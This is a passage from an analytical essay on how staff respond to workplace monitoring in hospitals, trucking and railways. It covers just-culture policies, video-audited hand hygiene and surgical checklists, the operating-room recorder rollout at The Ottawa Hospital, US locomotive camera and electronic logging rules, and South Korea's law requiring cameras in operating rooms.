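Hospitals have adopted just culture widely, with little visible effect on how staff expect to be treated. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, compared a survey of US hospitals with a national staff survey and with public quality ratings. Of the 270 hospitals that responded, 211 (79%) had adopted just culture, according to Physician's Weekly (2018). Edwards found no improvement in whether staff saw the response to errors as non-punitive, and no association between just culture and the quality ratings. The 33 hospitals whose respondents rated the effect of just culture as strongly positive had somewhat better peer review. Just culture may work where managers take it seriously, or respondents at well-run hospitals may rate most of their hospital's practices highly.

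The study's results don't show whether just culture is a bad idea or a good one that hospitals adopted only in name. A commentary published by ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, gives some reason to suspect the second. It describes hospitals that claim to have a just culture, and whose leaders can correctly define the three classes of behaviour, but that still discipline people unfairly under their personnel procedures.

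Many hospital staff expect to be blamed for their mistakes. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) summarises a national survey, published in 2021, of 191,977 respondents at 320 hospitals. More than 45% thought that their mistakes counted against them, 49% thought that event reports were about the person instead of the problem, and more than 59% worried that their mistakes stayed in their personnel files. The results had improved a little over the previous ten years.

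Those answers all came before March 2022, when a Tennessee jury convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. In December 2017 Vaught was helping in several units of a Nashville hospital and training a new nurse when she mistakenly gave Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, a paralysing drug. Murphey died. Vaught reported the error promptly. The hospital fired her eight days later, and she lost her licence. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Federal inspectors had found failings in the hospital's own systems, but nobody else from the hospital faced trial with her.

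Vaught had obtained the drug by overriding a safeguard, which nurses elsewhere said they had to do every day, so the override on its own would probably pass the substitution test. Her failure to notice the drug's warning label is harder to excuse. Prosecutors said she must have looked directly at it, but a distracted nurse can look at a label without taking it in, so reasonable reviewers could disagree about this failure. The prosecutor, however, did not have to accept her employer's view of it.

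Many nurses predicted that their colleagues would now hide mistakes. Fortune (2022) heard this "in interview after interview". Little research has tested the prediction. For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one academic hospital a few months after the verdict. All eight thought that such publicity might discourage prompt reporting. Some had been disciplined, or threatened with discipline, for small mistakes that no one would have noticed if they hadn't reported them. Some said they would now wait for a doctor's written order rather than accept a spoken one, even if this delayed treatment.

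Eight volunteers can explain why a nurse might stop reporting, but a comparison of actual reports from before and after the verdict would be far more useful for showing how many did. An earlier survey in Washington State, which followed another nurse's fatal and well-publicised drug error, found that half of nurses expected an error to count against them and close to a third hesitated to report one. Nurses were therefore afraid long before the Vaught case, and it's difficult to say how much the verdict added to that fear.

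In March 2024 Kentucky passed a law that protects health workers from criminal liability for unintentional harm. A hospital can't promise its staff that protection itself. A nurse there could still lose her job over an error, because the law covers only criminal liability.

### When the employer already has the recording

The Danish immunity applied to information that people had reported, and an ASAP limits what an airline may do with a pilot's report. Neither was a general protection for camera recordings. The FAA's rule on flight data does cover automatic recordings, but it restrains only the regulator, though a union gatekeeper usually stands between the data and the crew. A hospital with a long-standing just-culture policy shouldn't assume that staff think it applies to a new recorder, since the policy may not even mention video.

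Extending just culture to AI monitoring raises a deeper problem. Just culture developed as a trade. An air traffic controller who knew about a near miss could keep quiet, so the authorities offered protection in exchange for a report. Once an operating-room recorder is running, the hospital has the video whether or not the surgeon trusts the hospital. It therefore has less reason to offer protection, and the surgeon has less to withhold if the hospital breaks its word.

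Recorders also reveal many more violations than staff report. An official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, told FlightGlobal that controllers probably leave more than 10 incidents unreported for each one they report. Suppose that surgical teams in one hospital skip the final pause in 200 operations a year and report 2% of these omissions, the lower figure Marx cites for major errors. Managers hear of four. If they judge one in ten culpable, as in Reason's estimate, they will punish someone about once every two and a half years. A recorder that caught all 200 would lead to 20 punishments a year under the same policy. The true rates would differ, since neither estimate was about skipped pauses, but staff who remember how rarely the hospital used to discipline anyone will feel that it has become much harsher.

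Judging choices instead of outcomes makes AI monitoring worse for operators, because it means harmless recklessness deserves the same punishment as harmful recklessness. A hospital that depends on reports and complaints misses most harmless recklessness, so few people are punished for it. A model that scores every operation would let the hospital enforce the principle. That might be fair, and patients could well prefer it, but the nurses who welcomed just culture as protection did not expect it.

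Marx wondered whether the phlebotomist would have told the same story if she had expected discipline, or would have said that she had followed the procedure and couldn't imagine how the tubes got mixed up. With a camera at the nurses' station, she couldn't have said that, because the hospital would have seen her labelling the tubes in the wrong place. But it would not have seen the annoyed patient and the bright lights, which explain why she did it, unless it also filmed the bedside.

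Operators can still withhold that explanation. While US safety investigators were studying a pipeline explosion that killed three people in Washington State in 1999, prosecutors opened a separate criminal inquiry, and several employees then refused to answer questions from either. A model can flag that a team didn't pause, but a just-culture review can't classify the case without learning what the team knew, because that determines whether they forgot, misjudged the risk or disregarded it. The New Zealand pilots had no report to withhold, so they stopped the recording instead.

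Staff never had a right to conceal a skipped sponge count from the patient, so their loss of bargaining power is not simply a loss for safety. A recording can also protect the weaker members of a team. It can show, for instance, that the surgeon dismissed a nurse's request for the pause, or that a manager who now wants her punished for skipping it had watched other teams do the same for months. Without the recording, she might have only a colleague's memory to rely on.

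The hospital could try to restore the trade by adapting the Danish bargain to recordings. It would not discipline anyone for a skipped check that the team explained within 72 hours, except in cases of intoxication, sabotage or falsified records. Before judging an unexplained case, reviewers would have to watch a sample of other teams. Dekker recommends that a safety department separate from line management handle incidents, and that colleagues from the same profession take part in the decision. The same people could review the recordings.

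Some staff would come forward only because they knew the camera had been on. The hospital would still learn why they skipped the check, which the video couldn't show. A surgeon who explains the same omission every week and changes nothing is a harder case. Reason wrote his foreword partly with such people in mind, and no hospital should let a form filed within 72 hours protect them indefinitely.

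It is unknown whether just-culture policies make staff more likely to use recorders. The Danish and American evidence is about reporting, and no published study seems to have compared how often staff disable or refuse recorders in hospitals with and without a just-culture policy that covers the video.

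## Deployment design: how a tool is introduced and what it gives back

Before a monitor records anybody, an employer decides what to store, whose name goes on a score, who sees the score first and how much say the staff have. Researchers have seldom tested these choices one at a time. The most useful evidence comes from two hospitals near New York City, where outside auditors watched video and sent back results within minutes. The auditors were people, but a model could do much of their work, so the findings about feedback probably carry over to AI monitoring. The findings about acceptance may not carry over, since people in some experiments resented an algorithm's judgement more than a person's.

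### Hand washing on a hallway screen

Armellino, Hussain and colleagues (2012), in *Using high-technology to enforce low-technology safety measures*, studied a 17-bed intensive care unit from June 2008 to June 2010. Cameras covered every sink and sanitiser dispenser, and sensors in the doorways detected people entering and leaving. Auditors passed anyone who cleaned their hands on the way in or out and failed anyone who didn't. For 16 weeks the unit displayed no results, and staff passed on 3,933 of 60,542 occasions, or 6.5%. The hospital then displayed results on electronic boards in the hallways and e-mailed summaries to supervisors. Staff passed 81.6% of the time over the next 16 weeks and 87.9% over the following 75 weeks.

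The starting figure makes compliance look worse than it was, because the video auditors counted hand cleaning only if it happened within 10 seconds of entering or leaving. *High-tech handwashing* (Today's Hospitalist, 2012) reports that observers at the hospital had earlier put compliance at 60%, using a looser definition. The auditors applied the same standard before and after the boards went up, so the definition can't explain the rise. But the study had no comparison unit, so something other than the boards might.

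The boards showed results by room, shift and type of staff, updated every 10 minutes. They grouped senior (attending) doctors separately from everybody else and named nobody. Bruce Farber, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the auditors could have tracked individuals, since they could see people in the video. The grouping also protected some staff less than others, because on a shift with only one attending doctor, the score for attending doctors would identify that person.

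### Live feedback in 23 operating rooms

Long Island Jewish Medical Center, in the same health system, tried the method on its surgical checklist in 2013 and 2014. The hospital had used the checklist since 2007, and its own spot checks showed near-perfect compliance, yet serious preventable errors continued. Auditors checked the video every two minutes. To pass each of the checklist's three pauses, the surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist had to read from a yellow-backed card, pay attention and pause at the right point. The pause before the incision had to last at least 60 seconds, and the other two at least 30 seconds each.

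After two months of baseline measurement, the hospital retrained everyone. It then randomly assigned operating rooms, rather than single operations, to receive feedback or not. Rooms with feedback got text alerts such as "time out failed", and large screens in the hallways and lounges displayed their results. A small support team contacted any room that failed a time-out so that the staff could repeat it properly. In the final phase, every room got feedback.

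| Pause | Baseline | Trial: no feedback | Trial: feedback | Later: feedback everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | 25.4% | 39.7% | 64.1% | 90.8% |
| Before the incision | 16.3% | 62.7% | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| Before leaving the room | 31.7% | 51% | 65.8% | 84.3% |

(The trial's published summary gives 77% for the pause before the incision in rooms without feedback. The 62.7% in the full text fits the reported odds ratio of 3.37 much better.)

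Feedback helped with all three pauses, but the rooms without it improved too. Their pass rate for the pause before the incision rose by 46 percentage points, and feedback added another 22. Some of the 46 points probably came from retraining and some from staff moving between rooms, since a nurse who had learned to pause properly in one room could do the same in another.

The auditors had no sound, so a team could have passed by standing attentively around a yellow card for a minute without confirming the right patient or the right side. The hospital recorded no wrong-site operations or instruments left inside patients during the study, but such errors are too rare for that to mean much. Arrowsight, which supplied the auditing, paid for the study.

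The hospital deliberately collected no individual scores. It blurred the video until staff were indistinguishable except by size and gender, sent no audio to the auditors, and deleted the video after each audit. The researchers thought these limits, and a promise not to punish teams for missing targets, helped win over both union and non-union staff.

The same system also helped staff by texting them when the next patient had arrived. The average gap between scheduled operations was 41.4 minutes in rooms with feedback, against 48.1 in the others. Across all operations, including those added at short notice, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Still, surgeons who dislike being audited may tolerate the system more readily if it gets them home earlier.

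### Recording everything or only events

Event-triggered recording saves video only when a sensor detects something of interest. CBIA reports that two fleets in the trucking study by Bell, Taylor and colleagues produced more than 400,000 clips. At 30 seconds each, that is about 3,300 hours. If the 315 vehicles had each run for 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, continuous recording over two years would have produced 1.26 million hours. By that estimate, the fleets kept roughly 0.3% of the possible footage, which leaves far less for a manager to browse or a lawyer to demand.

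But the trigger determines what anyone can learn from the clips. An accelerometer detects hard braking but misses a driver who reads his phone for a mile without incident. It also selects bad moments, so a supervisor who sees only clips will rarely see careful driving. A clip that begins 15 seconds before the driver brakes may not show that a van had spent the previous minute cutting in front of the truck.

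An organization can observe work continuously without storing a continuous record of it. The operating-room auditors followed each case from start to finish, but the hospital kept no video that could be used in a later dispute. An AI model could also follow the whole case, then delete the video once it had scored the pause. The hospital could still let a team save the recording for a few days to contest a bad score.

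No published trial seems to have compared how often people disable event-triggered and continuous recorders. Truckers rated event-triggered cameras only slightly better for privacy than continuous ones, so switching to event-triggered recording alone is unlikely to win over people who object to the camera.

### Team scores and personal scores

Team scores worked in the intensive care unit, but other research on hand washing supports individual feedback. *Hand hygiene behavior change*, a review and pilot study, concludes that compliance stayed low with counting devices alone and rose only when individuals got their own results. Behaviorist Book Club, a site that summarises behavioural research, describes a 2010 driving study in which a group chart helped a little and adding personal scores helped more. However, the personal scores came after the chart, so drivers had also had more time to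 improve.

A team score gives members little information about their own performance. If one nurse in a team of 20 goes from cleaning her hands half the time to every time, the team's score rises by only 2.5 points, and she may not notice. Colleagues who always comply may resent a poor score they can't do much about. The intensive care unit dealt with this through its supervisors, who knew the hospital was judging them on the score and urged their staff to have a better shift. This puts pressure on individuals without naming them on a screen, but some may find it no gentler than being named.

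The surgical pause fails if the surgeon keeps working while the nurse reads aloud, so a score for the whole team describes what happened better than a score for the nurse. For an act that one person controls, such as cleaning hands or watching the road, a private personal score seems better, with only the total going to managers. Each person can then see what to change, and no one receives a list of offenders.

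### Who sees the result first

Farber told Today's Hospitalist that supervisors were already receiving the results during the 16 weeks before the hallway boards went up, but compliance stayed at around 10%. It rose only when the staff could see the results themselves. He thought a sign in the hallway was harder to forget than an e-mail. The boards were also public and updated far more often than a manager's summary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who saw the results first.

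*Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems*, a review, describes a test on three wards of badges that sensed alcohol and turned from green to amber to red if the wearer didn't clean their hands. Compliance tripled to 66.5% with this immediate signal, and held up in the next phase without it. When staff later got tables and graphs instead, compliance fell. The tables came last, after the novelty had worn off, which may have counted against them. (Even immediate feedback may not work indefinitely, given how monitored hand washing declined elsewhere after 20 months.)

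Managers play a larger part in the trucking evidence, because the monitors that NIOSH endorsed came with coaching. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) reports that Virginia Tech researchers found coaching worked better within a week of the event. A flashing light can alert a driver that he braked hard, but it can't help him work out that he follows too closely whenever he is running late, or change the schedule that makes him late.

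Managers can also remove obstacles that staff can't. Infection Control Today gives the example of putting out lotion for people who avoid washing their hands because soap irritates their skin. The evidence therefore fits giving the result to the operator immediately, while there is still time to correct the mistake, and giving patterns soon afterwards to the manager, who is obliged to act on them. Nobody appears to have tested this order against its reverse in the same workplace.

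### What a privacy mode can cost

A privacy mode limits what a monitor captures or shows, for instance by blurring faces, turning off sound or closing a shutter. Two systems at Long Island Jewish allow an unplanned comparison. In 2013, staff reportedly accepted video that was blurred, silent and quickly deleted. In 2019, some people there sabotaged the OR Black Box, which also blurred faces but recorded sound and could keep video for up to 30 days.

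Sound and storage may explain the difference, but the hospital also changed other things between 2013 and 2019. The people who ran the project wrote the first account of acceptance, while a journalist reported the sabotage, so dissent in 2013 could have gone unrecorded.

Each protection also removes something useful. Without sound, the auditors couldn't check what the team said, and the researchers wanted audio in future studies. A privacy mode is best used where the employer has no safety reason to look. When a trucker closes a shutter in his bunk, for example, little is lost compared with removing audio, because nobody needs to monitor a sleeping driver.

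### How Ottawa prepared its recorder

While preparing to introduce its operating-room recorder, The Ottawa Hospital interviewed 15 patients, 17 clinicians and 9 administrators. According to *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program*, patients mostly expected the recorder to keep them safer, but they wanted clear information before surgery. Administrators supported it and insisted that nobody should use the recordings to punish staff. Clinicians ranged from enthusiastic to threatened. They worried most about privacy and legal consequences. Some feared it would harm relations within the team, and some distrusted hospital management. Several were willing to take part because they trusted the project's leader, an anaesthetist at the hospital.

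The team responded by creating a website that answered common questions and recruiting 10 champions from nursing, anaesthesia and surgery. It sent most messages through these champions and department heads because it believed people would raise doubts more freely with colleagues than with researchers. Two patient advisers reduced 34 themes from the interviews to 10 messages for a poster and pamphlet. The hospital put a sign on the door of the recorded room, and surgical teams now confirm the recording in their briefing before each operation.

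Patients and clinicians have four chances to opt out, the last up to 48 hours after surgery. Recording continues during emergencies, when there is no time to ask the people who rush in, but they can still withdraw afterwards. For studies that collect no personal identifiers, the ethics board accepted implied consent (people take part unless they object), provided the hospital publicised the recorder widely.

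Much of this explained the device without changing it. A committee of clinical leaders had backed a pilot in January 2016, and the champions, who already supported the recorder, helped write the applications for the grants that paid for it. Frontline staff therefore had some influence before the purchase, but more over how the recorder would be introduced than over whether to introduce it. The right to opt out gave them more power than the website did, because anyone who still wasn't persuaded could opt out instead of unplugging the equipment.

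If any one person can have a recording removed, a hospital can lose many recordings even when few people object. Suppose eight staff and one patient are involved in each operation, and each independently has a 2% chance of opting out. The hospital would lose about 17% of its recordings (1 − 0.98⁹). At 5% each, it would lose 37%. The Ottawa team recognised that it couldn't predict participation, and its account of the rollout gives no count of opt-outs or tampering, so the account isn't evidence that the preparation prevented resistance.

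The team expected the work to take six months, but it took 15. Most of the delay came from contracts, approvals and unforeseen costs. Installation closed the operating room for a week. A hospital that promises staff a careful introduction needs to budget for one, or managers may drop the consultation when the schedule slips.

### Starting small or starting silently

Ottawa began with one room and a trial run of the equipment, which made the project easy to reverse. A single room also lets reluctant staff work elsewhere, so little resistance in the first year may be a poor guide to what will happen when every room has a recorder.

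The trucking fleets phased in functions instead. Slides from the CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, show that at three of the sites the devices recorded without feedback for five months, then added dashboard lights for six, then coaching for another six. The silent period gives the employer a baseline, but drivers who discover it later may feel that the company set a trap. In the intensive care unit, managers told staff about the cameras beforehand. Jennifer Bell, who led the trucking research, advised employers at a NIOSH webinar to communicate with everyone affected in advance and to use the device to reinforce existing safety policies rather than introduce new ones. Her advice is sensible and informed by experience, but no experiment has compared a phased start with switching everything on at once.

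### Bus operators who watched their own eyes

People often have to judge a monitor before they have used one. In *Transit drivers' reflections on the benefits and harms of eye tracking technology*, Murphy, Grame and colleagues (2024) let ten city bus operators try eye tracking first. Each drove an out-of-service bus along a set route wearing glasses that tracked their gaze, then watched a video of the road with a marker showing where they had looked. The researchers interviewed them about what they saw.

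Several operators wanted the playback for training. One pointed out that ordinary training videos show the road but not which mirror an experienced driver checks before a turn. Another had noticed how little some colleagues move their eyes and wished everybody could watch their own recording. One thought managers should watch too, because the people who design the routes and tell drivers how to drive them don't drive a bus every day. Drivers could then use the recordings to complain to managers about a badly placed bicycle lane or crosswalk.

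The operators also saw risks. One warned that "it could be used against you" in court after an accident, and another approved of the technology as long as nobody used it to build an AI that would take his or her job. Promising better training wouldn't address that second fear, since building such an AI might require recordings of expert drivers.

The ten participants were volunteers, their employer helped to run the study, and nobody's pay or job depended on the results. The glasses only measured gaze, whereas an AI camera in a cab would score attention. The study supports the modest conclusion that operators who see their own data can think of uses for it that they would welcome, but still keep in mind who else might want it.

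### Tools that arrive without instructions

Nurses often get much less preparation than this. Wells and Park argue in *AI Comes for Nursing* (AI Now Institute, November 2026) that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools "with no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error". The report also covers scheduling and record-keeping software, so only part of it concerns patient monitoring.

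The AI Now Institute is an advocate and calls its health care research "action-oriented". Its report cites a nurses' union survey and a magazine article for the claim about responsibility, though the claim could still be right. The article, Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, describes how Epic's sepsis model became hospital policy despite its flaws, leaving nurses to deal with the consequences. A separate survey of nurses, reported by Pearson (2026) in *As AI becomes integral to nursing, AI involvement becomes key*, found that one in five had AI tools appear in their work without announcement or explanation. Almost half (46%) had received no AI training in the past year, and only 8% said their organisation had clearly explained what it wanted them to do with AI.

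Operators may resist even a good tool when it is unclear who is responsible for acting on it or overriding it. Suppose a sepsis alert prompts a nurse to call a doctor, but she thinks it is wrong. She may have to answer for a wasted call if she follows it, but if she dismisses it and the patient deteriorates, the log will show that she ignored a warning. She might reasonably prefer a tool that leaves no log, or tick whichever answer looks safest for her. Before switching the alert on, the hospital could state in writing that a nurse who follows it in good faith won't answer for its errors, that one who overrides it must record a reason, and that a named person must adjust the threshold when too many alerts are false.

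### Whether willing sites explain the success

Careful introductions may succeed because hospitals with willing staff are the ones that choose them. Ottawa had its chief executive's support, a culture that favoured research and four other Ontario hospitals to learn from. The two video-auditing studies came from one health system, whose leaders wanted the cameras. Staff attitudes also differ before a hospital introduces any tool. The review *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision* contrasts a Danish survey with a Canadian one. The Danish staff were neutral or positive about recorders and worried little about data, while the Canadian staff were more concerned about data and lawsuits.

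Careful introductions could appear to reduce tampering simply because hospitals with willing staff choose them more often. In a hypothetical group of 100 hospitals, half have willing staff and half have reluctant staff. People disable recorders in 5% of operations at the willing hospitals and 25% at the reluctant ones, however the recorders are introduced. If 40 willing and 10 reluctant hospitals choose a careful introduction, their average will be 9%, compared with 21% for the rest. Someone comparing the two groups would credit the careful introduction with preventing more than half of the tampering.

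This objection applies less to the trial at Long Island Jewish. Rooms didn't volunteer for feedback, so willingness can't easily explain why rooms with feedback did better. But every room had the same blurred video, retraining and assurances, so the trial supports live feedback without showing whether the careful introduction mattered.

To find that out, researchers would have to randomise how the recorder is introduced. They could recruit hospitals that had decided to buy the same recorder, survey staff on their willingness to accept it, and randomly assign each hospital either a standard installation or one with interviews, champions and a say for staff in the rules. Both groups would have the same recorder, feedback and opt-out rights. The researchers would mainly measure the share of eligible operations with a complete recording, but would also count disabled cameras, opt-outs and requests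 to work elsewhere. If careful preparation helped only where staff were already willing, the sceptic would be largely right.

Such a trial would be expensive, because people in one hospital influence each other. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per hospital and ρ measures how similarly colleagues behave. With 60 staff in each of 20 hospitals and a ρ of 0.05, the 1,200 participants would provide about as much information as 304 unconnected people. Randomising rooms within one hospital would be cheaper, but staff would tell each other who had been consulted, and those left out might resent the recorder more than if nobody had been asked.

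## Compulsion: making monitoring mandatory and tampering an offence

Some operators will decline a monitor however carefully their employer introduces it, and some employers will never buy one, but a law can compel both. Governments have required monitoring in passenger locomotives, trucks and South Korean operating rooms, and have argued for decades about requiring video in cockpits. None of these measures depends on a trained model, so they are better evidence of how people react to compulsion than of how they react to AI.

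### The case for compulsion

Operators who refuse monitoring put other people at risk. Train passengers can't see what the driver is doing, and patients under anaesthetic can't see who is operating on them. When a trucking company and its drivers agree to do without cameras, other road users bear part of the risk but have no say in the decision.

Voluntary monitoring also tends to miss the people who need it most. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 drivers cause half its crashes. If 80% of the 90 careful drivers accept a camera but only 20% of the 10 dangerous ones do, the company will be monitoring 74 drivers who account for only half its crashes.

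Whole companies can opt out in the same way. The US railway regulator estimates that only 1% of small freight railroads have cameras facing the crew. Competition makes this worse, because a trucking firm that strictly enforces limits on driving hours may lose customers to one that doesn't. A mandate removes that disadvantage if the government enforces it on every firm.

All this assumes that the monitor works. If it doesn't, a law spreads the cost to everyone and makes the tool harder to abandon.

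### When refusal is justified

Compulsion takes away operators' right to refuse a bad tool, which is one of the few defences they have against it. Suppose a drowsiness camera wrongly flags an alert driver on one shift in 20, and his employer sends him home unpaid each time. Over 240 shifts he loses 12 days' pay. He has good reason to refuse the camera until someone has tested it on drivers like him, especially if he offers to keep using an older alarm in the meantime.

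Workers can also have good reason to refuse an accurate tool if their employer misuses the data. The women truckers who complained of voyeurism by the staff reviewing their videos had a strong objection, however accurate the cameras were.

Lack of consultation is a weaker reason by itself. A patient's claim to a safe operation doesn't depend on whether the hospital consulted the nurses first. But nurses often know where a tool will fail, so a hospital that hasn't consulted them may be wrong about whether the tool is safe. That gives nurses a better reason to demand a delay and a hearing than to veto the tool permanently.

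Each of these arguments supports refusing openly and stating what would end the refusal, but none justifies secretly disabling a warning that a colleague may rely on. A law could let operators challenge a tool before an independent body and bar penalties based on the tool's scores until that body decides. The recorder could usually stay on in the meantime, unless the operators objected to the recording itself.

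### Cameras in passenger locomotives

In 2015 Congress mandated cameras for the lead locomotives of intercity and commuter passenger trains. The resulting regulation, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023), requires cameras facing both the track and the crew. They must record whenever the locomotive is moving and keep at least the last 12 hours of video in a memory built to survive a crash. The rule gave railroads until 12 October 2027 to equip their fleets. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains Final Rule*, railroads must keep the recording for a year after a reportable accident.

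The rule classes the cameras as safety devices, so tampering with one is a federal violation. Engineers and conductors who do so can lose the certification they need to work. The agency described a video of a freight engineer who had covered the cameras facing him and then apparently played a game on an electronic device while his train was moving. He was filmed by another camera on the ceiling, which he seems not to have known about.

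The agency admitted it didn't know how common such tampering was. The passenger railroads' association said it wasn't a known problem, but the freight railroads' association considered it inevitable. Besides setting penalties, the rule requires each system to monitor itself for faults and railroads to download a sample from its memory once a year to check that it works. Routine checks like these would have exposed Chicago's silent police cameras much sooner.

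A railroad may still discipline an engineer for what the video shows. The rule mainly limits how supervisors can search for violations. If they use the cameras to test whether crews follow the rules, they must choose employees at random and complete the test within 72 hours of the end of the shift. A supervisor who dislikes a union representative therefore can't search months of video for a moment when she glanced at a phone. The agency can also reject a railroad's testing plan.

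The unions welcomed random selection. One of them, SMART, also argued that Congress's ban on using recordings to retaliate against employees extended to ordinary rule violations found on video. The agency disagreed because catching violations such as phone use was one of the rule's purposes.

The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen objected to any use of the cameras for testing. It predicted that crews would put performing for the camera ahead of responding to events, and that surveillance would cause resentment. It also feared that railroads would lose interest in a confidential scheme for reporting near misses if they could look for trends on video instead. The Federal Railroad Administration replied that railroads had used cameras for years without any such observable effect.

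However, the agency couldn't measure the benefits either. It searched the research but found no usable estimate of how well the cameras prevent accidents. It put the net cost at roughly $40 million to $85 million over ten years and described the benefits only in words.

The engineers' union nevertheless supported the ban on tampering. It wanted cameras held to the same standards as event recorders, which log speed and braking. A union can dispute how managers use recordings without defending members who tamper with the cameras.

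NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy objected in *FRA's Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices Is Inadequate* (2023) that the rule didn't require sound recording and left out freight trains. After a freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, investigators had only 20 minutes of video from the cab instead of the 12 hours the NTSB had recommended.

Because the rule excludes freight railroads, freight crews have less clear protection than passenger crews, whose cameras are mandatory. The largest freight railroads told the agency that they would soon have about 20,500 crew-facing cameras, all installed voluntarily, though the choice was the railroads' and not the crews'. The unions opposed a freight mandate but asked the agency to extend the rule's protections to crews whose employers had installed cameras anyway. The agency declined, saying only that it expected freight railroads to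 follow similar practices and could reject a testing programme used for retaliation.

AI would make the passenger rule harder to apply. Random selection limits surveillance because a supervisor watches only some shifts. A model that scored every shift wouldn't single anyone out, but it would create the constant surveillance that the engineers' union feared. Regulators would have to decide whether scoring everybody satisfies a rule meant to stop supervisors from targeting individuals.

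### Truckers who obeyed the clock and drove faster

The US government has limited truckers' hours since the late 1930s, and truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded the limits for just as long, according to *‘Data Driven’ Review*, Marc Levinson's review of a book on surveillance in trucking. Paper logs were easy to falsify. In 2012 Congress required electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record when the truck is running. The government began enforcing the requirement lightly in December 2017 and strictly in April 2018.

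The daily limits stayed at 14 hours of work, including up to 11 hours of driving. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20% of bus and large truck crashes involve a fatigued driver. The Department of Transportation expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year.

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this using millions of roadside inspections and federal crash records. They compared small carriers, most of which had to install the devices, with large carriers that generally had them already. The researchers report in MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that the most serious hours violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate began, and by more than 50% once enforcement became strict.

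But drivers also broke other rules more often. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking that unsafe driving (including speeding, following too closely and improper lane changes) rose by about a third among carriers that had to adopt the devices. Crashes rose by 11.6% among independent owner-operators and by 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks. An earlier version of the study found no decrease in crashes for small carriers. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* says only that the mandate may have contributed to an overall increase in crashes, and that caution is reasonable because many other things affect them.

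Scott's explanation in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* was that the mandate had reduced productivity, so drivers tried to work faster. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour, but log only 11 hours, now has to average more than 65 to cover the same distance legally. That gives him a reason to speed if his pay depends on miles.

Some critics said the researchers should have counted only crashes related to fatigue. But the mandate could have reduced those crashes without making the public any safer. Suppose that 20 of every 100 crashes involve fatigue. If those fall by a third, to about 13, while the other 80 rise by a tenth, to 88, the total is about 101. A study of fatigue-related crashes alone would miss the increase in other crashes.

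Overdrive's *Post-ELD mandate crash data a knock on hours regs, too* argues that the hours rules are as much at fault as the device. If more drivers obey the limits and crashes don't fall, the limits may be poorly designed. The study can't separate the two explanations, because the mandate tightened enforcement of the rules without changing them.

This is the clearest case of a mandate changing the form of resistance instead of ending it. Truckers could no longer easily falsify their hours, so some kept to the limits by driving less safely, which undermined the limits' purpose. That meets the definition of gaming, although many were probably just trying to earn what they had earned before. An AI camera that detected speeding would close off that option too, but drivers still wouldn't be paid for the miles they lost.

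### South Korea's operating rooms

In South Korea, the pressure for cameras in operating rooms came from patients and their families. *Installation of CCTVs in Operating Rooms, How Should We Prepare?* (Kim, 2022) cites ghost surgery as one reason, in which someone other than the chosen surgeon operates while the patient is unconscious. In 2016 a young man, Kwon Dae-hee, died after surgery at a plastic surgery clinic in Seoul. Asia Economy's *Pre-Implementation Adjustments?* describes how operating-room video revealed his treatment there. His mother campaigned for a law requiring cameras, and in a 2020 poll reported in Kang's *Surgical Room CCTV Installation Should Be Mandatory*, 89% of the public supported such a law.

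South Korea's operating-room camera law took effect on 25 September 2023. Hospitals and clinics must install cameras wherever they operate on unconscious patients, and must record if the patient or a guardian asks. They must keep the video for at least 30 days, and may record sound only if the patient and all the staff agree. The Nation's *Surveillance cameras to be a must in South Korean hospital operating rooms* (2023) puts the maximum fine for violations at 5 million won, then about $3,700.

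Before the law requiring cameras in South Korean operating rooms took effect, 93.2% of doctors in a Korean Medical Association survey opposed it, and 55.7% said they would consider closing their operating rooms. The association was campaigning against the law, so these figures are better evidence of anger than of what doctors would do. Asia Economy's *Installation of Operating Room CCTV, 93% of Doctors Oppose* also reports that 64% preferred harsher penalties for ghost surgery, and about 40% suggested cameras at the entrance to the operating room. An entrance camera would record who went in without filming the patient's body, but it wouldn't show who operated.

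Twenty days before the law took effect, the medical and hospital associations asked the Constitutional Court to suspend it. They said it violated doctors' personal rights, according to The Korea Times' *Doctors' associations file constitutional petition over surveillance camera mandate in operating rooms* (2023). The medical association's president told Asia Economy that doctors would avoid active treatment for fear of complications. That would be a serious harm, and counting cameras could not detect it. A researcher would have to check whether surgeons began turning away riskier patients.

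The National Human Rights Commission had already supported a more limited form of recording. Jeong reports in *Human Rights Commission* that it thought recording was necessary to prevent fraud, but only with a request and consent. The final law largely follows that approach by letting the patient decide whether to record, whereas the operator or employer controls most monitoring in other workplaces. But a frightened patient may not know she can ask, or may not want to offend the surgeon about to operate on her.

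Hospitals can also lawfully refuse to record on grounds that include emergencies, unusually risky operations and serious interference with the training of junior doctors. Patient groups complained that there were too many exceptions and that 30 days was too short. Their complaint about the exceptions has some force, because risky operations are among the most likely to end in a dispute and a patient may reasonably want to know whether a trainee operated.

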